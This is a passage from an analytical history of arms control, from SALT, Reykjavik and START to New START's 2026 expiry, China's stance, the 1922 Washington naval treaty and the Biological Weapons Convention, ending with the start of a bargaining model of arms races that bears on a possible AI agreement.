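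Détente, the easing of US-Soviet tension in the early 1970s, is harder to treat as a separate cause because SALT was a large part of it. Nixon wanted a deal before the November 1972 election and hoped better relations would lead Moscow to help him get out of Vietnam. These motives help explain why he signed in May 1972 on terms that Nitze thought he should have refused, but not why the Soviet Union agreed to talk in June 1968, when Johnson was still president and the Vietnam War was at its height.

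Parity explains the Interim Agreement better than it explains the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government refused a freeze at 80 ICBMs and accepted one at about 1,600, so the numbers plainly mattered, even though satellites had also removed the need for inspectors. The ABM Treaty might have been possible somewhat earlier, because it did not require equal forces. Moscow needed enough missiles to be confident of retaliating, and both countries needed to doubt that defences were worth the money.

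### The Senate's demand for equal limits

The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August 1972. The Interim Agreement was not a treaty, so it did not need a two-thirds majority, but many senators disliked its ceilings, which allowed the Soviet Union more missiles than the United States. Henry Jackson, a Democrat who was close to Nitze, proposed amending the measure that approved it to state that any future agreement should not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate passed the measure with his amendment in September, and the Interim Agreement took effect on 3 October.

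In 1964 the Soviet Union, then the weaker side, had rejected a freeze that would have kept it behind. In 1972 the US Senate raised much the same objection to the limits on missiles, even though the United States had three times as many strategic warheads. Kissinger could explain that bombers and MIRVs made up for having 1,054 ICBMs to the Soviets' 1,618, but the missile counts were much easier to understand.

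Jackson's amendment left open what the two countries should have equal amounts of. At a White House meeting on 31 October, Nitze said that equal totals of missiles and bombers would not be enough without equal throw-weight. He wanted the next agreement to count the Soviet Backfire bomber, whose range the two sides would dispute for years, but not the American aircraft in Europe.

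## Nuclear treaties as the balance shifted again, 1973–2026

Senator Jackson got his equal limits on paper. In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers, and in June 1979 Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty on that basis. The ceiling would have fallen to 2,250 by the end of 1981, which would have required the Soviet Union to scrap roughly 250 of its about 2,500 missiles and bombers. Another ceiling of 1,320 covered missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles.

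The Senate never voted on SALT II. Nitze, Ronald Reagan and other critics complained that it did not address the Soviet advantage in throw-weight. Cameron (2025), in *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the 1980s treaty talks, points out that this complaint was about the danger to American land-based missiles, which carried only 24 percent of American strategic warheads. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Both governments more or less kept to its limits until 1986, when Reagan dropped them and blamed Soviet violations.

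The Senate accepted the 1972 deal but not SALT II, even though both the forces and the ceilings were closer to equal in 1979. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan is part of the reason, but parity may also have made SALT II harder to sell. In 1972 Kissinger could reassure senators with a three-to-one American lead in strategic warheads, and by 1979 that lead had shrunk to less than two to one.

### Reagan's missile defence

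On 23 March 1983 Reagan, now president, announced a research programme, later known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), for a defence against ballistic missiles, much of it in space. He hoped it would eventually make nuclear missiles useless. The Soviet Union had no prospect of matching it soon, having abandoned Avrora, its own national missile defence project, in October 1967 as unworkable.

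Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, replied that the United States was trying to acquire the ability to strike first. He might have thought so because an imperfect missile defence is much more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits to be attacked. Suppose SDI could stop 80 percent of incoming warheads. If the Soviet Union fired 5,000 warheads first, about 1,000 would get through, and the United States would still be destroyed. Now suppose the United States fired first. Cameron cites research showing that about 300 Soviet ICBMs would have survived an American attack in 1979. If each carried four warheads, 240 of the 1,200 would get through. If more accurate American missiles left only 50 Soviet ICBMs, 40 warheads would get through. Soviet submarines would add to these totals, but they carried only about a fifth of Soviet strategic warheads.

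Reagan said he had no such plan, and he probably meant it, but Soviet planners had to think about later presidents too. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in March 1985, wrote to Reagan that space weapons could serve both defence and attack. He predicted "an extremely dangerous build-up of offensive potential", according to the Nuclear Museum. Klein, writing for the History Channel, says Gorbachev also feared that the Soviet arms industry would use SDI to demand more money.

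Moscow wanted an agreement to stop SDI, but the programme also made it reluctant to cut the missiles it might need to overwhelm a working defence. When new talks opened in March 1985, Soviet negotiators therefore insisted that any cuts in missiles depend on new limits on space weapons. The Americans refused to link the two.

### Reykjavik and the offer to share

Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons, including the heavy missiles that worried Americans most, and to remove medium-range missiles from Europe. In return, both countries would promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep work on space-based defences inside the laboratory during that time. According to the Office of the Historian, Reagan called the proposals "very encouraging" but objected to the limit on testing.

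That afternoon, according to an American record at the National Security Archive, Reagan made a counteroffer. The two countries would sign a treaty to eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles and move to defences in stages, and the United States would share "the benefits" of its defence. He argued that with no ballistic missiles left, nobody could use a shield to cover a first strike, but it would still protect both countries against cheating and against missiles from elsewhere. After the summit, he called SDI the "guarantee against cheating", in remarks that the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media reproduces.

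Gorbachev did not believe the United States would share its most advanced military system, and he pointed out that it would not even share oil-drilling technology with his country. This was a good argument, since a government that considers drilling equipment too useful to give an enemy is unlikely to hand over such a system.

The timing of the offer was also bad for Moscow. The Soviet Union would be giving up its main weapons as the defence came into service, which nobody expected before Reagan left office in January 1989. A later president would have to keep the promise, against the advice of generals who knew that a defence is easier to beat once you understand how it works. A treaty would have helped only a little, since in the same speech Reagan proposed new provisions that would override parts of the ABM Treaty, then 14 years old. Sharing the benefits of a defence also need not mean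 sharing the technology.

Reagan argued that history gave Gorbachev reason to trust him. He recalled that when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it had offered to turn them over to international control, and that it could have dictated to the whole world but had not. Gorbachev said he would like to go on to his next question. The offer Reagan cited, the Baruch Plan, was a poor example, because under it, too, Moscow would have had to accept controls first and rely on Washington to give up its advantage later.

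On the second day, Reagan and Gorbachev seemed to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons, but the summit ended without a deal because they could not agree on whether SDI research had to stay in the laboratory. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, later argued that the restriction would have done little harm because the research was at such an early stage. If he was right, the largest disarmament deal anyone had discussed failed over a lead that did not yet exist and might never have. Still, agreement in principle was far from a treaty, and both leaders' generals and allies would probably have objected to abolition.

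Gorbachev then gave up the demand in steps. In April 1987 his negotiators suggested a list of devices that neither side would put into space, which would have allowed some research outside the laboratory. In September 1989 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, said Moscow would sign a treaty on strategic weapons without a new agreement on space. The Soviet Union settled for a statement that it might leave the strategic arms treaty if the United States left the ABM Treaty. The prospect of an American lead blocked the deal at Reykjavik but delayed arms control only briefly.

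### The INF Treaty's unequal cuts

Gorbachev and Reagan first reached agreement on medium-range missiles. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped making a deal on these missiles conditional on SDI, and that December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

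To reach zero, the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many of these missiles as the United States. It also dropped its demand that the treaty count British and French missiles, which could reach Soviet territory. Gorbachev complained at Reykjavik that he had made this concession and that the Americans would not take a single step in return.

The deal was less uneven than the missile counts suggest. Soviet medium-range missiles threatened Western Europe but could not reach the United States. The American missiles, deployed in Europe from 1983, could hit the Soviet Union, some within minutes. Moscow may have thought it fair to give up two missiles to remove one of those. Still, the side with the larger force accepted a much larger cut, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a country will never give up a numerical lead.

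The treaty also let each side's inspectors visit the other's missile bases and watch the missiles being destroyed. Soviet leaders from Stalin to Khrushchev had refused or sharply limited such visits. The Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in nuclear weapons for about 15 years before it accepted these inspections, so parity alone had not been enough to change its position. Gorbachev, who was opening up Soviet society, had much less to fear from foreign inspectors.

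### The limits of START I

Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush did not sign the larger treaty, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), until 31 July 1991. It limited each country to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads. No more than 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,540 on heavy ICBMs. Only the Soviet Union had heavy ICBMs, and the limit halved them, from 308 to 154.

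At Reykjavik, Gorbachev had suggested simply halving every category of weapon, so that each side kept the same mix of weapons. Reagan replied that the Soviet Union would still have more afterwards. American negotiators wanted extra limits on Soviet ICBMs because they wanted to change the Soviet mix. "We want to affect their force structure," Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan.

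Cameron compares the two sides' positions in 1985 with the final treaty.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as a condition for cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy ICBMs | Stricter limits than on other weapons | The same treatment as other weapons | Half of them go |
| Air-launched cruise missiles | Legal | A ban above 600 km in range | Legal, with generous counting rules |
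| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | A ban above 600 km in range | Up to 880 nuclear ones each, outside the main limits and without verification |
| Mobile ICBMs | A ban | Legal | Legal, with up to 1,100 warheads |

The counting rules also favoured the United States. An American bomber with cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but a B-52 could carry 20, so 3,000 missiles on 150 bombers would use up only 1,500 of the 6,000 warheads allowed. Up to 180 Soviet bombers could count as eight warheads each while carrying 16, but Soviet analysts knew that their country could never build enough missiles to fill them. A bomber armed only with bombs or short-range missiles counted as one warhead. By one Soviet estimate, the United States could actually deploy about 8,340 warheads and the Soviet Union about 7,380. Some American officials thought the gap would be wider, at about 9,500 to 7,000.

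### Stability or advantage?

Many historians have seen START I as a joint effort to make nuclear war less likely. This reading goes back to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which argued that treaties should reduce the reward for firing first. Weapons that can survive an attack help to do this, while accurate weapons that an enemy can easily destroy make it harder, because their owner may feel he must use them or lose them. Writers use the term "strategic stability", which appears in START I's preamble, for when neither side has much reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for new weapons.

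The Soviet SS-18 was a clear example of a bad weapon by this standard. Each missile sat in a fixed silo and carried ten warheads, so an attacker who aimed two warheads at it could destroy ten. The 308 missiles carried 3,080 warheads, about three for each of the roughly 1,000 American ICBM silos. The treaty would reduce that to about 1.5 per silo. Anyone who worried about a surprise attack on American silos had good reason to want that cut.

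Cameron thinks stability was mostly a respectable name for American advantage. Reagan's officials began using the word prominently in 1982, under pressure from a large nuclear freeze movement, and applied it almost entirely to Soviet weapons. They called the new Trident II submarine missile stabilising because submarines are hard to find, and said much less about its ability to destroy Soviet silos. START I halved the number of Soviet SS-18 missiles and let the United States keep improving its submarine missiles. American officials noted privately that one of their proposed limits "would sharply constrain the Soviets, with little effect on the US."

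The argument over mobile ICBMs is his best evidence. A missile carried on a truck or train is much harder to destroy than one in a silo, which makes it desirable under Schelling and Halperin's theory. The United States spent years trying to ban these missiles. It said publicly that they were hard to count, which was true, but officials also complained among themselves that American forces had no effective way to target them. A government that wanted both sides to be able to retaliate should have seen that difficulty as an advantage.

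Cameron's evidence about American motives is convincing, but "primacy", the word in his title, may overstate what Washington got from START I. Even on the higher American estimate, the United States could deploy only about 36 percent more warheads than the Soviet Union, a far smaller lead than in 1972. The Soviet Union also kept its mobile missiles, which were probably its best protection against a first strike. The treaty left the United States free to extend its lead in accuracy, stealth and submarines, but it did not remove the threat of Soviet retaliation.

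Stability also mattered more to the outcome than Cameron allows when he writes that it played no significant independent role. Experts in the Soviet foreign ministry thought their country's silo-based missiles were dangerously vulnerable and wanted to rely more on other weapons. Gorbachev told the Politburo in May 1987 that parity meant a reliable guarantee that nobody would attack, and that counting rifle against rifle would make it impossible to build socialism. He was willing to give up SS-18s because he believed each side could still destroy the other.

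### A declining power signs

Gorbachev knew the bargaining was one-sided and complained to the American secretary of state that "American concessions are just sunflower seeds." At first he hoped that large offers would pressure Western governments to respond in kind. Later he needed the money. In February 1988 he said that his economic reforms could not succeed without a significant cut in military spending. In the summer of 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union dissolved that December, he hurried to settle the last disputes over START I before a meeting of the rich Western countries in London, where he hoped to get aid.

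The Soviet Union was still roughly equal to the United States in nuclear weapons when it signed START I in 1991, which is consistent with the parity argument. But parity does not explain why Moscow made most of the concessions. Soviet economic decline explains that much better. In 1964 a weaker Soviet Union had refused a missile freeze because it expected to catch up. By 1991 it had caught up and expected to fall behind again, so waiting would probably have brought worse terms.

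Russia was weaker still when it signed START II in January 1993. The treaty would have eliminated every land-based missile with multiple warheads, including all the SS-18s, while letting the United States keep multiple-warhead missiles on submarines. It never came into force.

### The end of the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Bush wanted defences against smaller hostile countries such as North Korea. Russia still had thousands of strategic warheads and could have overwhelmed any defence the United States was likely to build for years. But Russia was too poor to threaten an expensive arms race, so the United States lost little by leaving.

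Vladimir Putin responded by renouncing START II, which let Russia keep its land-based missiles with several warheads. In May 2002 he and Bush also signed a treaty to cut each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. For the next decade the two countries cut their offensive weapons without any limits on defence, although the ABM Treaty's preamble had linked the two. Russian officials never permanently accepted this and kept asking for limits on missile defence in later talks, which Cameron reads as an attempt to recover what Gorbachev gave away.

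### New START and its expiry

US President Barack Obama and Russian President Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026) lists its limits for each country: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total. The treaty came into force in February 2011, and in 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension it allowed.

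By then the wider arms control system was breaking down. The United States had left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and a year later Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START while promising to stay within its numerical limits. An American assessment in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* found that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

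In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one more year, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but never formally answered, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, instead demanded an agreement covering all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones, in which Russia has a large lead. He also wanted it to deal with the growth of China's arsenal. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Moscow would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did.

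The United States and Russia had about the same number of nuclear weapons when New START expired. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States had 5,042 warheads in January 2026 and Russia had 5,420, according to Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). Satellites could still count silos and submarines. Parity may be necessary for limits on the main nuclear forces, but it was not enough to keep them. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the main obstacles to an extension were the war in Ukraine and American worries about China.

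China also makes parity harder to define, because three rivals cannot each match the other two combined unless all of them have zero warheads. If the United States, Russia and China each accepted a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, the United States would face a combined 3,100. If it insisted on having 3,100 too, Russia would have half as many as the United States and would also want more.

### China's refusal

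China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, and its officials give much the same reasons whenever asked. In October 2026 Trump said he was consulting Russia and China about denuclearisation. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same scale as the American and Russian ones. She called the demand that China join disarmament talks at this stage unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to Sputnik's *特朗普稱正與中俄磋商無核化問題，中國外交部回應* (2026).

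Chinese officials also say that the countries with the biggest arsenals should cut first. Li Chijiang, China's disarmament ambassador, told the United Nations the same week that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions". He seems to have meant the United States, although Russia has slightly more warheads. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) reports that he also cited China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

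China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, an eighth of the American total, but the gap is shrinking. China had about 250 in 2013, by Kristensen and Norris's estimate. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands*, reports a U.S. Defense Department estimate that China will probably have more than 1,000 by the end of the decade.

The argument about size is good against a freeze or an equal percentage cut, either of which would leave China far behind. It is weaker against a common ceiling, because China's whole stockpile is less than half of New START's limit on deployed warheads. China could have accepted that limit and kept building for years, so its reluctance must have other causes too. One is probably inspection, since a country with a small force has more to lose if an enemy learns exactly where its weapons are. Another is politics. China did not follow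 up on its November 2023 nuclear talks with the United States, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit of the three countries. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits or timetable. The declaration and promise take up two sentences, which form the last of four points in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), after one on refined petroleum.

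Xi's statement before the meeting might matter more than the declaration. It left out the usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will discuss arms control, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. That morning Trump told Fox News that China had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. His account may well be inaccurate. If it is accurate, China would accept about 620 warheads to America's 3,000 or so, and it would be objecting to the terms rather than to having the smaller arsenal.

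There are good reasons to expect little from the promised dialogue. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls it useful but badly insufficient. He points out that the same three countries, along with Britain and France, have held formal nuclear talks since 2010 without tangible results. Feng thinks Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to end them, to win concessions on other matters. In any case, a risk dialogue would be at most a confidence-building measure, and rivals have agreed on such measures at every stage of the nuclear balance.

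Like the Soviet Union in 1964, China is behind, building quickly, and so far unwilling to accept limits on its main forces. The comparison is imperfect, because China kept a small arsenal for decades and showed no interest in equality. It may want only enough weapons to be sure of retaliating against a United States with better missile defences. It could then become willing to accept limits well before it reaches parity. The Soviet Union had about three-quarters as many ICBMs as the United States when it agreed to talks, whereas China, even with 1,000 warheads, would have about a fifth of the current American stockpile.

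## Limits led by the stronger side on warships and biological weapons

The United States proposed limits on battleships when it could probably have outbuilt every other country, and in 1969 it gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. Both times the side with the advantage acted first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a leader has no reason to accept restraint. Japan accepted the battleship limits in a treaty signed in February 1922, though they allowed it only 60 percent of the American tonnage. China, by contrast, has refused nuclear limits that would leave it behind its rivals, as the Soviet Union did in 1964.

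### Hughes's offer

In 1916 the United States began a programme of 156 warships, including 16 capital ships, the battleships and battle cruisers by which navies then measured their strength. By late 1921 it had finished one of the 16, and the other 15 were between 4 and 86 percent complete, according to the historian Thomas Buckley in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer, 1994). Britain, which still had the largest fleet, had ordered four giant ships in reply, and Japan was trying to build eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers.

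American secretary of state Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by offering to scrap all 15 unfinished American warships, on which his government had spent more than $330 million, and 15 older ones. He then named the ships he wanted Britain and Japan to give up. In the table, his proposal comes from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), and the final limits come from the treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922).

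| Country | New ships to give up | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage to give up | Final treaty limit, tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | 845,740 | 525,000 |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | 583,375 | 525,000 |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | 448,928 | 315,000 |

The American sacrifice was the largest and by far the most expensive. Britain had not started building its four new ships, and some of its 19 older ones had already been sent for scrap. Japan would also abandon its plans for eight ships.

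The limits set capital ship tonnage for the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, and allowed France and Italy 175,000 tons each. Aircraft carriers had separate limits, with the same ratio among the first three countries. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start building a capital ship for ten years. Japan insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list of ships to scrap, so the United States finished two more of its own and Britain built two. The United States also turned two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers.

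### Shipyards and fleets

The United States led in money and shipyards, but Britain had the larger fleet afloat. The treaty's lists initially let Britain keep 580,450 tons of capital ships, compared with 500,650 for the United States and about 300,000 for Japan. EBSCO, a reference publisher, describes the 5:5:3 ratio as close to the existing balance. But Hughes helped define that balance by giving credit for work already done on unfinished ships. This helped the United States, which had 15 of them in its yards.

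Buckley estimates that if all three countries had completed their programmes, the ratio of American to British to Japanese tonnage in 1928 would have been 10:11:9. The treaty held Japan to six tons for every ten American. On these figures, the United States did better with all three countries stopping than it would have with all three building. But the estimate assumes Japan could have paid for its ships. Japan's navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, had told a parliamentary committee in 1919 that Japan could not compete with the United States.

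The United States could afford a naval race but might not have chosen one. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson had proposed more than 50 additional first-line ships, which would have put the American fleet ahead of the British, but according to the U.S. Navy's history voters rejected his agenda the next year. Warren Harding's administration seriously doubted that Congress would pay even to finish the 15 ships under construction. Hughes was trading away ships that might never have been finished, much as the Pentagon did with missile defences in 1970. But the ships were already partly built, and Britain and Japan could not count on Congress to refuse the money to complete them.

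Some critics thought later in the 1920s that Hughes could have got better terms by finishing the ships first, but Buckley points out that few people in 1921 would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it. Hughes also wanted political concessions. The Harding administration made the naval treaty depend on the end of Britain's alliance with Japan, and a separate agreement among the United States, Britain, Japan and France replaced the alliance.

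### Why Japan took the smaller share

Japanese naval planners had believed since 1907 that they needed a fleet 70 percent the size of America's, because they assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific would have to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43 percent stronger than a Japanese fleet 70 percent its size, but 67 percent stronger than one 60 percent its size. The difference between the two ratios came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

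Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted 60 percent anyway. In Goldstein and Maurer's collection, the historian Sadao Asada explains that Kato thought a continued race would ruin Japan financially and that the essence of national defence was avoiding war with America through diplomacy. He also cared more about American bases in the western Pacific than about a few points in the ratio. In return, the United States promised not to build new bases or strengthen existing ones in the Philippines and Guam. Britain accepted a similar freeze at Hong Kong, as did Japan on several of its own islands.

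The freeze on bases made up for much of Japan's shortfall in tonnage. Suppose that, without a good base near Japan, the United States could bring only 80 of its 100 ships to a battle there. Its fleet would then be 33 percent larger than Japan's fleet of 60, which was too small an advantage to attack under the planners' rule. Japan could therefore be reasonably safe with a smaller fleet, much like a country with a second-strike capability.

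Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, was furious. He argued that the United States could use its industry to build a huge fleet once a war began, so Japan needed a larger one in peacetime. The navy minister recognized the same American advantage but concluded that Japan should accept the best terms it could get. The two men disagreed about how a weaker country should respond to a rival's potential. A limit stops the rival from using that potential now, but the weaker country may be worse prepared if the limit breaks down. Kato Kanji secretly cabled his objections to Tokyo, where the minister had already secured support for the deal.

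### What the codebreakers contributed

A small American codebreaking office in New York, run by Herbert Yardley, helped Hughes by reading Japanese diplomatic cables. On 2 December it decoded a message that Tokyo had sent four days earlier, authorising the Japanese delegation to accept 5:5:3 if pressed. According to the National Security Agency's history *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Hughes then had only to keep pressing, and Japan agreed about a week later.

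Another history from the agency, NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), is more cautious. It calls the decoded messages "of mixed importance", because some arrived late and repeated what the newspapers had already printed, but it agrees that they helped the Americans hold Japan to the minimum it would accept. The messages probably affected the terms more than whether Japan agreed. By Asada's account, Kato Tomosaburo had decided as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had no choice but to accept. Hughes learned from the cables that he did not need to split the difference at 65 percent.

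### Why the ratios fell apart

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Hughes had wanted to apply the same ratios to them, but France refused, and Britain privately wanted more cruisers. The naval powers then competed in building these ships instead. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed because the Americans and British could not agree about cruisers.

In Japan the treaty lost its main defender when Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923. Kato Kanji's faction had already rewritten the national defence policy that February to name the United States as the main enemy and call a clash inevitable. The cuts also hurt naval careers. The naval academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before. Three of the young officers in the attack of 15 May 1932, which killed the prime minister, came from the classes that had felt the cuts most. As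 fleet commander, Kato Kanji tried to make up for having fewer ships with relentless night exercises. One of them, in August 1927, ended in a double collision of four cruisers, with 120 casualties.

For a while, Japan's civilian governments kept cooperating with the United States. JACAR's *The US-Japan War Talks as seen in official documents*, from a Japanese official archive, says that all but one of the cabinets of these years did so under the Washington agreements. At the London conference of 1930, Japan got roughly 70 percent of the American tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers. Kato Kanji objected that 70 percent was the least Japan's security would allow, according to a U.S. State Department telegram from the talks. Japan signed despite its naval staff's protests. The parties also agreed not to start replacement battleships until after 1936, according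 to the NavWeaps text of the London treaty.

Then the Japanese army seized Manchuria in September 1931, and the cabinet fell that December. Japan asked for naval equality, which the Americans and British refused. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required, and the treaty ended on 31 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited the size and guns of ships but set no ratios. According to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, its 14-inch limit on battleship guns had a proviso in case one of the Washington treaty's signatories stayed out, and Japan did.

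The unequal terms may have contributed to the collapse, since they clearly gave Japanese officers a grievance and those officers eventually got their way. But the limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years, and a Japan bent on conquering China would probably have left an equal treaty too once it became inconvenient. Buckley puts more blame on Hughes's successors, who haggled over ratios and neglected the political agreements that had made the ratios bearable. American governments also chose not to build all the ships the treaty allowed, so Japan's actual ratio was better than the one in the treaty. A leader that wins favourable limits because of what it *could* build still has to build enough afterwards for its rival to take the limits seriously.

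### Nixon gives up biological weapons

Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would renounce biological weapons, and he added toxins the following February. Over the next three years the country destroyed its whole stockpile. It kept researching defences, although the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that Nixon stopped all research. The Foundation also reports that when Henry Kissinger presented a review to the National Security Council, its members overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

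Biological weapons are hard for an army to use. They take days to make anyone ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and a contagious disease may spread back to the country that released it. Nixon also had a better way to deter a biological attack. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said the United States would respond to one with nuclear weapons. Protests were also growing over American use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons was an easy way to look peaceful, and Nixon kept the herbicides and tear gas.

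*Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, notes that Nixon ended the biological weapons programme just as 25 years of work had paid off. This weakens the common explanation that he gave up a useless weapon, but the decision could still be rational. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who lobbied Kissinger, argued that the United States had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. On this view, a rich nuclear power had more reason to discourage the weapon if it worked well.

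### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty banning biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time but dropped that demand in March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972, six weeks before Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, the Senate approved it in December 1974, and it took effect in March 1975.

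The convention had no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, which Baruch had refused to accept for atomic weapons. The Washington naval treaty had no inspectors either, and only required governments to report details such as each new ship's start date and size. But a battleship takes years to build, in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. A laboratory can grow anthrax in the kind of equipment it uses for vaccines, so satellite images cannot show which one it is making.

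Washington accepted this weakness because it was giving up its biological weapons anyway. Having renounced them first, it could not offer to give them up in exchange for inspections. That probably made little difference, since in 1972 Moscow was still refusing inspections of its missiles, which mattered far more to both governments.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, and it greatly expanded the programme afterwards. Within about two years it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation that secretly developed weapons. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed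 contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

Soviet scientists had persuaded their leaders that genetic engineering would make much better germ weapons possible. Some officials also seem to have assumed that the Americans were lying about having ended their program. If so, even a sincere and complete renunciation did not reassure them, perhaps because they could verify it no better than the Americans could verify Soviet compliance. Others may have seen a chance to lead in a field the Americans had left.

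The Soviet cheating seriously endangered everyone, since smallpox released by accident could have spread far beyond the Soviet Union. It did not give Moscow much power over Washington, which still had its nuclear weapons. A few hidden atomic bombs would not have given Moscow much power in 1952 either. A leading power without that protection would have taken a much greater risk by trusting an unverified ban.

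Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, counts both treaties among the precedents for an AI agreement. They are narrower precedents for a leader's restraint than they might seem, because neither Hughes nor Nixon gave up a weapon on which he thought his country's safety depended. The Baruch Plan would eventually have required the United States to do that. Nixon renounced a weapon he did not need. Hughes got unequal limits by giving up ships that the United States had not finished. Many admirals in 1921 considered the battleship decisive, but Hughes kept 18 of them and gave up only the chance to have more than anyone else.

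## Why the balance of power should help or block an agreement

In 1922 Japan accepted limits that left it with three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage. In 1964 the Soviet Union refused a missile freeze that would have left it behind. Both countries were weaker than the United States, so weakness alone cannot explain why one signed and the other did not. Bargaining theory offers several explanations, all of which start from what each side expects without an agreement.

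Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two players can share $100 if they agree how to split it, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player on average, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement. Here it runs from $30 to $70 for each player.

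### A race for a prize of 100

The same arithmetic works for an arms race. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, which might be lasting military superiority. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) Racing costs each country 5, and there is a 20 percent chance that the race ends in a disaster that destroys the prize for both. An agreement would avoid the costs and the disaster, so the two countries would have the full 100 to divide. If *d* is the chance of disaster and *p* is a country's chance of winning if there is no disaster, then racing is worth

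*V* = 100 × (1 − *d*) × *p* − 5

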